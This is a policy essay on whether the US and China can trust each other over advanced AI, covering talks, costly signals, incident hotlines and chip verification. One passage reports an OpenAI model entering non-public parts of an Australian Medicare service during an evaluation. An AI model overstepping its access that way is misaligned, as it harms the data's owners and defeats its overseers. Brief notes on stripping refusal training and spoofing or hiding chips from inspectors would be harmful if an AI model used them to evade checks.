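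In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain at least a temporary lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries, and use AI to achieve military superiority. In his plan, the coalition would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy, which included promoting democracy, and its adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition.

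In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei wrote that the researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, seemed to want only to make useful technology but were "beholden to an authoritarian government". He added that this government had violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad. Because he cites the government's conduct as well as its type, readers cannot tell how far his distrust would fall if China behaved better abroad but stayed an autocracy.

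Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) argues that AI could remove a limit on autocrats' power. Autocrats today need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people will refuse the worst ones. AI could do their work without refusing. Amodei singles out China because it combines skill in AI with autocracy and a surveillance state, and he says he has no particular animus against it. He also warns that democracies could turn the same tools on their own citizens, and that AI companies might seize too much power.

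The argument is most convincing about repression at home, which is a separate matter from whether a state keeps its agreements. It extends to foreign policy if soldiers' reluctance also restrains autocrats from attacking other countries. But replacing soldiers with machines would also weaken a restraint on democracies, because it would spare their voters the casualties. Advanced AI could therefore make autocracies more dangerous and also narrow the difference between democracies and autocracies on which the democratic peace relies.

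Official American texts have varied in how much weight they give regime type. President Biden's 2022 National Security Strategy warned of powers that "layer authoritarian governance with a revisionist foreign policy", so it objected to the combination of the two. President Trump's 2025 strategy sought good relations with other countries without imposing democratic change on them. Yet Trump has declared the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as Pew Research Center notes. A Chinese official might find the 2025 strategy reassuring but the declaration alarming, since a state can seek dominance over a rival without caring how the rival is governed.

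Some prominent Americans have argued for limited cooperation without expecting China to change. In 2023, Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison urged the two governments to begin talks on AI arms control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended a new dialogue on advanced AI as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said there should be no illusions about the countries' differences, which he described mainly as differences of interest and approach.

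### The Chinese case against American intentions

Chinese officials accuse the United States chiefly of seeking hegemony. In March 2023, Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. A month earlier, China's foreign ministry had published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which lists American coups, wars, sanctions and restrictions on Chinese technology companies. Much of this criticism concerns American conduct, some of which is well documented. American restrictions on advanced chips, for example, are explicitly meant to limit what China can do with them.

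The foreign ministry also objects to American efforts to spread democracy, so regime type matters to Chinese distrust too. Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of the United States, wrote in *The Plot Against China?* (2021) that in Chinese eyes the greatest threat to national security has long been American interference aimed at changing China's political system and undermining the Communist Party. Chinese leaders voiced the same fear after 1989, and it appears much stronger among the elite, who have more to lose, than among the public.

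Such officials would read Amodei's 2024 essay as confirmation. It proposes a single plan to deny China chips, gain military superiority and promote democracy. He wrote as a private citizen, but Chinese readers may not see it that way. Patell and Guest quote a study by Xiao (2025) of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go-playing program. The researchers consistently linked the company's capabilities to American state power.

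Patell and Guest use this finding to argue that a rival may assume close ties between American companies and the government even where few exist. The assumption has some basis. Patell and Guest also note that the Pentagon made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that Washington could buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent. Xiao's evidence covers capabilities, though, and does not establish what the researchers, a small and specialised group, thought Washington intended.

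Amodei made the same inference about China in his remark about DeepSeek. Americans have a stronger basis for it, because Chinese companies cannot openly defy the Communist Party, whereas American companies can sue their government. But the inference raises the perceived threat on both sides, because each counts a new model from the other's private laboratories as an advance by the rival state. The American public shares some of this caution. The think tank American Compass found that most Americans were sceptical of sharing technology with China, even though more Americans wanted closer economic cooperation than further separation.

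Chinese advocates of cooperation usually ask the United States to set regime type aside. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said that all countries have equal rights to develop AI regardless of their social system, and it opposed drawing ideological lines. That position also serves Beijing's interests, because it would weaken the case for keeping chips from China. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, argued in 2020 that the two countries could work together to reduce the risks of military AI. Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao have joined Western colleagues in calling for limits on dangerous AI systems. People like Fu and Yao show that cooperation has supporters in China, but outsiders can't easily tell how much they influence Xi.

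### How much of the distrust comes from regime type

These beliefs can be roughly sorted by whether they would survive if the rival changed only its regime. American unease about being overtaken mostly would, because a democratic China of the same size would have the same power. EconoTimes reports that Republicans were uncomfortable with China equalling or surpassing American power. Economic rivalry would survive too. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, 56 percent of respondents saw China's economic power as a greater threat than its military power. But doubt that anyone inside China could expose a secret AI programme would weaken considerably if the country gained a free press and an opposition.

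Chinese resentment of chip controls and of American support for Taiwan would persist if the United States were an autocracy with the same policies. The fear that Washington wants to bring down the Communist Party would probably fade, although autocracies have also undermined each other's governments. Regime type therefore seems to explain a modest part of the Chinese public's grievances against the United States and a larger part of Chinese leaders' fears.

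Distrust of a rival's conduct is not always easy to separate from distrust of its regime type. Americans may judge Chinese conduct in the South China Sea more harshly because they already distrust the Chinese government, and Chinese readers may see an ordinary trade dispute as containment for similar reasons. Some conduct also follows from the regime. Beijing's censorship, for example, limits what foreigners can learn about its AI programmes, so an American could reasonably attribute the resulting doubt to either conduct or regime type.

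### Whether a lower democracy rating costs the United States trust

V-Dem's downgrading of the United States, and other raters' disagreement with it, may offer a way to test whether foreigners trust a country for being a democracy. If they do, a fall in its rating should reduce their trust somewhat, at least among those who notice. Trust in the United States on AI was fairly low in spring 2025. Across 25 countries surveyed by Pew, a median of 37 percent trusted it to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 percent for the EU and 27 percent for China.

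Foreign opinion then moved roughly as the theory predicts. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026 and found that people in many countries now view China more positively than the United States. But tariffs and an American war with Iran could explain that even if the democracy index downgrade had no effect. No study seems to have surveyed the same people before and after a downgrade, or told a random half of its participants about one.

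Differences within countries suggest that the rating matters less than politics. In Australia, 53 percent of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15 percent on the left. Both groups were judging the same American institutions, though they may have disagreed about how democratic the United States was and probably also disagreed about its president.

Chinese opinion of the United States does not fit well with the timing of the decline V-Dem recorded. Favourability towards the United States in the Tsinghua survey rose from 1.85 out of 5 in 2024 to 2.38 in 2025, the year of that decline. The Carter Center found opinion worsening towards the end of 2025, when the main complaints were trade and Taiwan. Chinese officials are even less likely than the public to change their views because of V-Dem's downgrade, since their foreign ministry was already publishing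 reports on the failings of American democracy in 2021. The downgrade could matter more to them indirectly, if weaker checks on the president make an American promise easier to break.

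## What Washington and Beijing have signalled on AI

Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have held talks on AI, said that humans should control the use of weapons, and agreed to warn each other of accidents. How much either side should have learned from this about the other's intentions depends on whether a government planning to exploit its rival would have behaved differently.

### Geneva and Lima

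The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them. The two sides issued no joint statement. The White House reported in its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) that the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese foreign ministry reported taking a "stern stance" on American restrictions, according to a translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

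An untrustworthy government would also have attended the Geneva talks, since they took little of its officials' time and let it complain and learn how the other side thought about AI. The choice of delegates revealed more, though about each government's priorities rather than its trustworthiness. China put its department for North American affairs in charge, while the United States sent security and technology officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw them as a way to manage particular risks.

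That August, a Chinese press release pointed to a second round. But *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 Asia Society analysis, reports that the channel did not continue after the American administration changed. It attributes the failure mainly to staffing, because the generalist diplomats and White House aides who ran the talks had no authority over advanced models. The talks could therefore lapse without anyone breaking a promise.

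At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the statement.

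The statement on human control is weak evidence of good intentions because a government planning an attack would also want its leaders, rather than a machine, to decide when to launch it. The United States had already adopted the policy on its own in 2022, so it gave up nothing by repeating it. Neither government can inspect the other's command system, and the readout does not define human control. A president with ten minutes to act on a computer's warning of incoming missiles is formally in control but may have little choice except to trust the warning.

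Each side can still reasonably expect the other to keep this promise, since keeping it serves both. But a promise that is believable because it serves the side making it may be little evidence of how that side would behave when it could gain by cheating.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists aircraft, beef and poultry but not AI. Trump told Fox News that the leaders had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other". Bessent told CNBC that the talks would aim to keep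 powerful models away from non-state actors.

The omission matters because a leader faces an audience cost only for breaking a promise that the audience has heard about. The White House may just have wanted to advertise sales to farmers and manufacturers, but the omission made the dialogue easier to drop. Either government would also share Bessent's stated aim, whatever it intended towards the other.

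By September, public alarm about AI had grown, and Amodei had called for tighter regulation, which he thought would need cooperation with China. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China compete. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Each side dismissed calls for restraint as a trick to help its rival. The Chinese suspicion had some basis, since Amodei also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power.

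On 20 September in New York, Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press report *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the subject in one sentence, which did not mention the proposal. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks. This made agreement easier but left unaddressed the restrictions China had objected to in Geneva.

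Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with an agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel. The two governments described the agreement in nearly the same words, which ChinaTechNews quotes.

| | White House text | Chinese State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on establishing it |
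| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to the White House, the two sides agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Beijing's text kept the ordinary one. If American officials later took "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced systems, China would expect the channel to cover an accident with a less advanced model, but the United States would not. Each government could then believe it had kept the agreement and accuse the other of breaking it.

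After the visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further, saying that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). Applied to AI, this would rule out seeking a decisive strategic advantage. But both Trump and Bessent say China is behind in AI, and a government that is behind benefits from this principle whether or not it would follow the principle once ahead. The same pledge from the United States would be somewhat better evidence of intentions, because the United States would be giving up more.

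### Shenzhen

Before the leaders' third meeting of the year, Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the new dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, The Straits Times reported. China's public summary of the September agreement included neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

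Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The narrower wording might allow a drone to choose a target by itself once a commander had ordered the operation, which the broader wording would forbid.

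According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi called for keeping AI under human control and Trump called for cooperation, but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The military understanding therefore seems to rest on one American official's television interview. Beijing has not denied it, but if either country deployed an autonomous weapon, its government could say it had never published a promise not to.

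In substance, this understanding goes further than the nuclear one. Machines that act without waiting for a human may win battles, so a state that wanted to exploit its rival would have a motive to break the promise. Signing a version with a published text and some means of checking compliance would be evidence of trustworthiness, because such a state would be reluctant to sign it. Without a published text or checks, that state could agree and then cheat unnoticed.

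Trump also assured Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Even if Chinese officials take this at face value, the assurance lasts at most until Trump's term ends in January 2029.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes found that the governments had not announced a date for it. Neither government appears to have reported a separate session by early December, although officials could count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. It is also unclear from the public statements who would staff the incident channel, what would trigger an alert, or what the recipient should do.

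The Asia Society analysis suggests an innocent reason for such gaps. It found that neither government had a single body with both the skill to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has most of Washington's testing skill but cannot control whether a company releases a model. The White House pushed out the center's new director in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. Beijing had not clearly authorised any agency to evaluate the risks. A trustworthy government with this problem could also miss a deadline, so the silence is weaker evidence of bad faith than it would be from a well-organised government.

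### Acts that point the other way

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip with a licence, but Bessent said China had ordered few because it wanted to build its own supply.

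Chip controls are in one respect a stronger signal than the pledges, because they cost American companies sales, but they don't necessarily signal aggression. A government would restrict chips whether it wanted permanent dominance or feared what China might do with them. Bessent defended the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A defensive policy can still threaten a rival, as Britain's fleet did before the First World War.

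The controls also make reassurance harder by raising the stakes for China. If they work, China falls further behind and has more to lose from mistakenly trusting the United States, so its trust threshold rises even if its opinion of American intentions stays the same.

Beijing may also struggle to tell whose policy it is seeing. According to AsiaOne, Bessent had earlier spoken of differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, then played them down after the trip. The tightening just before Shenzhen could have been a deliberate message or the work of one department on its own timetable.

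In Shenzhen, Trump also vowed to block "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). The vow is compatible with a bilateral hotline, but it rejects the kind of UN-led global rules that China has asked for since Geneva. Like any promise of cooperation, it did not bind him, and part of its audience was American.

American officials have their own complaints about China. Biden complained in Lima about cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. Shortly before the May summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The State Department also sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite imagery that it said had helped Iran strike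 American forces.

These are accusations by a rival government, and some concern companies that may have acted without orders. The alleged theft is the most relevant to an AI agreement because, if it happened, it suggests a willingness to break rules in secret when the gain is large. But a country that cannot buy the best chips has an unusually strong motive to copy the models trained on them, so such theft is imperfect evidence of whether it would cheat on an agreement that gave it something in return.

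### Weighing the acts

A costly signal is more convincing if the rival can observe compliance and the sender can't quickly undo the act.

| Act | What the sender gives up | Whether the rival can observe it | How easily the sender can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks | Officials' time | Yes | Easily, by not meeting again |
| Human control of nuclear use | Very little, since both sides want it | The words, but not compliance | Easily and in secret |
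| Dialogue and incident channel | Little until there is an embarrassing incident to report | Partly, if unreported incidents come to light | Easily, by staying silent |
| Human role in military AI | Possibly speed in battle | The words, but not compliance | Easily and in secret |
| American chip controls | Sales, and some Chinese goodwill | Mostly | By changing a rule, though China cannot recover lost time |
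| Alleged Chinese theft of AI | Risk of sanctions and prosecution | Partly, after the fact | Hardly, since copies persist |

None of the four cooperative acts requires a sacrifice while also being observable and hard to reverse. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 percent of trustworthy governments and 90 percent of untrustworthy ones would make each of three pledges. A Chinese observer who initially sees a 0.2 probability that the United States is trustworthy would raise it only to 0.23 after all three, even if each pledge counted as independent evidence. If 70 percent of trustworthy governments and 95 percent of untrustworthy ones would tighten chip controls just before a summit, seeing the United States do so would then lower the observer's estimate to 0.18. An American observer could make the same calculation with Chinese pledges and Chinese hacking, and also end up slightly more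 distrustful.

### What a hotline can do without trust

A channel for AI incidents can be useful even if agreeing to it reveals almost nothing about either side's intentions. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, although neither trusted the other. Each wanted to avoid an accidental war, and even a government willing to start a war on purpose would have wanted that.

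AI creates new ways to make such a mistake. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Had it entered a Chinese government network, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack, especially if they assumed American companies work closely with the state. Tsinghua CISS, the centre behind the Chinese opinion survey, has published a similar warning that governments which distrust each other could misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation.

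An attacker could also use the hotline to call an attack an accident, so how informative an alert is depends on when it arrives and what it contains. Suppose Beijing detects an intrusion and thinks accident and attack equally likely. If Washington then calls to say it was an accident, Beijing learns little, because an attacker who had been caught would probably say the same. If, to use invented figures, Washington would make that call after 95 percent of accidents and 80 percent of attacks, the call raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to 54 percent.

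An alert is stronger evidence of an accident if it arrives before Beijing has noticed anything and includes the details needed to shut the intruder out. If accident and attack seemed equally likely beforehand, and American officials would send such an alert after half of all accidents but only 5 percent of attacks, receiving one raises the probability of an accident to 91 percent. Sending it also reveals to a rival that an American company lost control of a model and which defences the model got past. The risk of revealing this makes an honest alert informative, but it also gives an honest government a reason to keep quiet.

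The channel can fail in other ways. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points out that the two countries share no criteria for when an incident warrants notifying the other and no common understanding of how to respond. One side may also refuse to talk, as China's defence ministry did when it declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

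### Whether repeated contact builds trust

Many people who work on these talks would think this accounting too strict, because it treats each meeting as a message and ignores how regular contact affects the people involved. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments should get used to talking before an emergency. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, thought that starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, could "build more mutual trust".

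The US and Chinese armed forces have had a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement since 1998, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take it as evidence that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some use in it. But China cancelled the meetings in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The Lima readout welcomed their resumption.

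Contact can change minds, as Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev did, but it doesn't necessarily make judgments more accurate. Carter came away from his meeting with Brezhnev more confident than the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan later justified. Regular attendance and friendliness are weak evidence of trustworthiness, because a patient deceiver would show both.

The better argument for repetition is that a working channel produces evidence a summit cannot. If one side reports an embarrassing accident and the rival later confirms the details from its own records, the report is some evidence of honesty, because a deceiver might have preferred to hide the accident. A few years of such reports would be better evidence than the same number of joint statements, though they would still reveal little about behaviour at much higher stakes.

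Each government would also learn more from the other's willingness to keep meeting when relations are bad than from its willingness to meet when they are good. A government that values the talks mainly for publicity has little reason to keep sending officials during a crisis over Taiwan. A commentary in China-US Focus calls it reasonable for China to suspect American motives in the AI dialogue, but urges both governments to build a long-term mechanism that a downturn would not interrupt. The 2026 dialogue has so far existed only during a thaw, with a trade truce in force until 10 January 2027 and another meeting between Trump and Xi due in Miami in mid-December.

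## Commitments and verification that depend less on trust

The pledges that Washington and Beijing exchanged up to late 2026 gave neither side much reason to raise a low prior on the other's trustworthiness. A government can still make its pledges more believable by arranging to lose something if it cheats, or by giving up the means of cheating. It can also let its rival check what it is doing, which can work even if the rival's opinion of it never improves.

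### Four kinds of costly signal

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) sorts costly signals into four kinds, based on when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The first three AI examples in the table come from CSET and the last from Patell and Guest.

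| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does keeping its word change the payment? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Promising publicly to test AI models |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Building large facilities for testing AI |
| Installment cost | Over time | No | Accounting for the use of chips in data centres, year after year |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, it recovers the payment by keeping its word | Keeping chips abroad, where the host can seize them after an attack |

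A government that hoped to dominate its rivals with AI would also want good testing facilities, so building them is weak evidence of restraint. Accounting for chips is better evidence because it could expose a forbidden project, which is a risk only for a government that is cheating.

In 2017, Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults to test how people respond to each kind. In the scenario, Country X threatened war over territory, and respondents read that the signal's cost to X was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat on a scale from 0 to 6.

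| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made a threat more credible only if it was reducible. For the other kinds, a low cost did no better than none, perhaps because a sender that chooses a low cost seems half-hearted. The wording probably also affected the answers. A signal without any cost should be equally credible in all four rows, yet the averages in the no-cost column range from 3.11 to 4.45. Reducible costs showed the steepest rise partly because they started lowest, and at high cost they were about as credible as tied hands. The experiments tested threats, not promises of restraint, so they are only indirect evidence about reassurance.

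### When the prize outgrows the penalty

Patell and Guest want the United States to reassure its rivals for its own protection, because a rival that expected the worst might attack before American AI became too strong to resist.

An American promise would have to hold even after AI had made the country far more powerful. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose an aggressive government would lose 5 units from damage to its reputation if it broke the promise, and gain 100 from dominating its rivals. In their model, it would break the promise, because such a government keeps its word only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain. The penalty might also shrink as American power grew, because other countries would be less able to punish the United States.

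If the penalty did exceed the gain, aggressive and restrained governments would both keep the promise, so the rival would be safe without learning which kind it faced. Tying hands can therefore protect a rival without raising its prior. Sunk and installment costs cannot, because a government incurs them whether or not it attacks.

A reducible cost, such as assets that the United States places with a third party and loses if it attacks, could in principle be as large as necessary. But if the assets were returned on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips, which the United States could house in another country and keep using remotely, so the deposit would never have to end. Setting the size of the deposit is hard because an amount that seems enormous today could be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. A country with overwhelming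 power might also take its chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment, before the host could destroy the chips.

### When the government changes its mind

Patell and Guest's type shift problem is that intentions can change. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may grow more ambitious once domination comes within reach. Suppose a rival is certain that the United States is restrained today but thinks it will turn aggressive with probability p before it gains a decisive strategic advantage. Let V be what the rival loses if the United States then attacks, and c what it loses by starting a preventive war now. Waiting costs the rival p × V on average, so it holds back only if

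p ≤ c / V

If subjugation would be 20 times as bad as a preventive war, war becomes the better choice once the chance of change exceeds 5 percent. This assumes the advantage is certain to arrive. If the rival sees only a one-in-four chance that it will, the threshold rises to 20 percent.

The result also assumes that a government will attack if it turns aggressive. With a penalty large enough to deter even an aggressive government, a change of leaders matters only if the new leaders value domination more than was assumed when the penalty was set. A strong enough penalty therefore helps with both problems, whereas any help from evidence about the character of today's leaders is short-lived.

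### Giving up the means of attack

A foreclosure guarantee is a step that makes a later attack very difficult or impossible, whoever is in power. For example, the United States might build AI systems that lack the ability to design new weapons, or that have it but always refuse to use it against other countries. A rival that was sure of this would not need to trust American leaders.

Nobody can offer such a guarantee yet. Developers cannot make AI systems refuse reliably. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply remove its refusal training. The rival would have to check every system it knew about and rule out secret ones. A permitted system might still invent something with military uses, or help build a successor without the restriction.

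Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Their operator might make them detect an attack that had not happened, and an enemy might prevent them from detecting a real one. A limit on location is simpler, because a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory only has to detect its own position. The rival would still need to know that there were no unrestricted missiles elsewhere. Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept constraints like these today.

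### What Washington could do now

The more practical proposals would make an attack politically harder. AI companies could include respect for other countries' sovereignty in their model specifications, the documents that set out how a system should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, an attack designed to prevent retaliation.

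Whether such a law constrained anyone would depend on small details. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Presidents can also limit what they tell Congress about covert action, sometimes indefinitely, so Patell and Guest suggest tightening the rules on such disclosures too.

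They would also give Congress a fuller view of Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most secret weapons. The defense secretary can currently restrict reports on some of these programs to a handful of legislators and staff. Ending that option for weapons derived from AI would increase oversight, but Beijing might infer from the change that such weapons were coming.

These measures reassure only an observer who believes that American institutions restrain presidents. A requirement to consult Congress would do little to reassure a Chinese official who thinks Congress is as hostile as the White House. V-Dem has also recorded a decline in checks on the president, which gives even a less suspicious official some reason for doubt. Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough, though several together might be.

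### What Beijing would have to offer

Patell and Guest leave open how other countries would adapt their proposals. China could easily copy the model specifications and the diplomacy, but it has no independent legislature to consult and no opposition to expose a breach. Its leaders could disregard a law against first strikes whenever they wished. Beijing would therefore have to rely more on commitments that foreigners could enforce or observe, such as chips held abroad or inspections inside China.

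American policy is an obstacle to the first of these. The restrictions of November 2026 cover advanced chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, so a Chinese deposit of American-designed chips in a third country would probably need an exemption from Washington. China is also short of advanced chips, which would make the deposit a greater and more convincing sacrifice, but Beijing would be less willing to make it.

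An autocracy's secrecy is probably a greater obstacle than a democracy's changes of leader when two governments are trying to start an agreement. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is complying today has little reason to worry about the rival's next leader. Inspections could make up for some of the secrecy, and as they improve, changes of leader become the more serious problem, because inspections cannot show what a future president will do. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran after a change of president, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying.

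Autocracies also change leaders, and less predictably. American elections have fixed dates, so negotiators could schedule a review for after the next one, or wait until then to return a deposit. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows when Xi will leave office or who will replace him.

### Why checking lowers the bar

Verification lets an observer cooperate with a state that would like to cheat, provided that the risk of detection deters it, whereas a reassurance signal requires the observer to decide whether the sender is trustworthy. In the earlier example, cooperating was worthwhile if the rival was at least 2/3 likely to cooperate, or about 95 percent likely if betrayal would be disastrous. The table shows the share of untrustworthy states that inspections would have to deter to reach those probabilities, assuming that trustworthy states always comply.

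| Prior | Share to deter at ordinary stakes | Share to deter if betrayal is disastrous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | 74% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 52% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 94% |

The prior matters much less for inspections than for signals. When it falls from 0.2 to 0.05, a signal has to supply nearly five times as much evidence, but inspections have to deter only a few more cheats in every hundred. An American who deeply distrusts Beijing could therefore accept almost the same inspections as one who mildly distrusts it. The stakes still matter a great deal, because an observer who fears disaster needs inspections that deter nearly every cheat, even with a prior of 0.5.

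### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three claims governments might want to verify about each other.

| Claim | What is available now or soon | What needs more development |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are where their owner says | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Chips that report their own location and resist tampering |
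| Known chips are not training a large model | Limits on the data that leaves a group of chips | Rerunning a sample of the work in a data centre both sides trust |
| The model under test is the one in use | Basic versions of secure hardware that runs only code both sides approve | Hardware that can withstand attack by a state, and better tests |

Servers in known places can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals, since replies from farther away take longer. The weakness is that anyone who extracts the secret key that identifies the chip can make it appear to be somewhere else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates these timing checks as novel but not invasive.

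The limit on data works because chips must exchange huge amounts of data to train a large model together, but much less to answer users' questions. Inspectors might let a group of 128 chips communicate freely with each other but allow very little data in or out. The group could then answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the chips.

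Most of the proposed verification methods need years of research. In the meantime, governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

### What inspectors could miss

Inspectors can monitor only the sites they know about. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can usually find an undisguised data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with a tenth as many chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container.

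Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government trying to hide a site could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Ownership records are incomplete enough to allow this. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, since China is building its own supply.

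Research is harder to police than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody could reliably find every group of chips that small. But researchers usually need larger experiments to learn whether a new method works at scale, and those experiments would be easier to detect.

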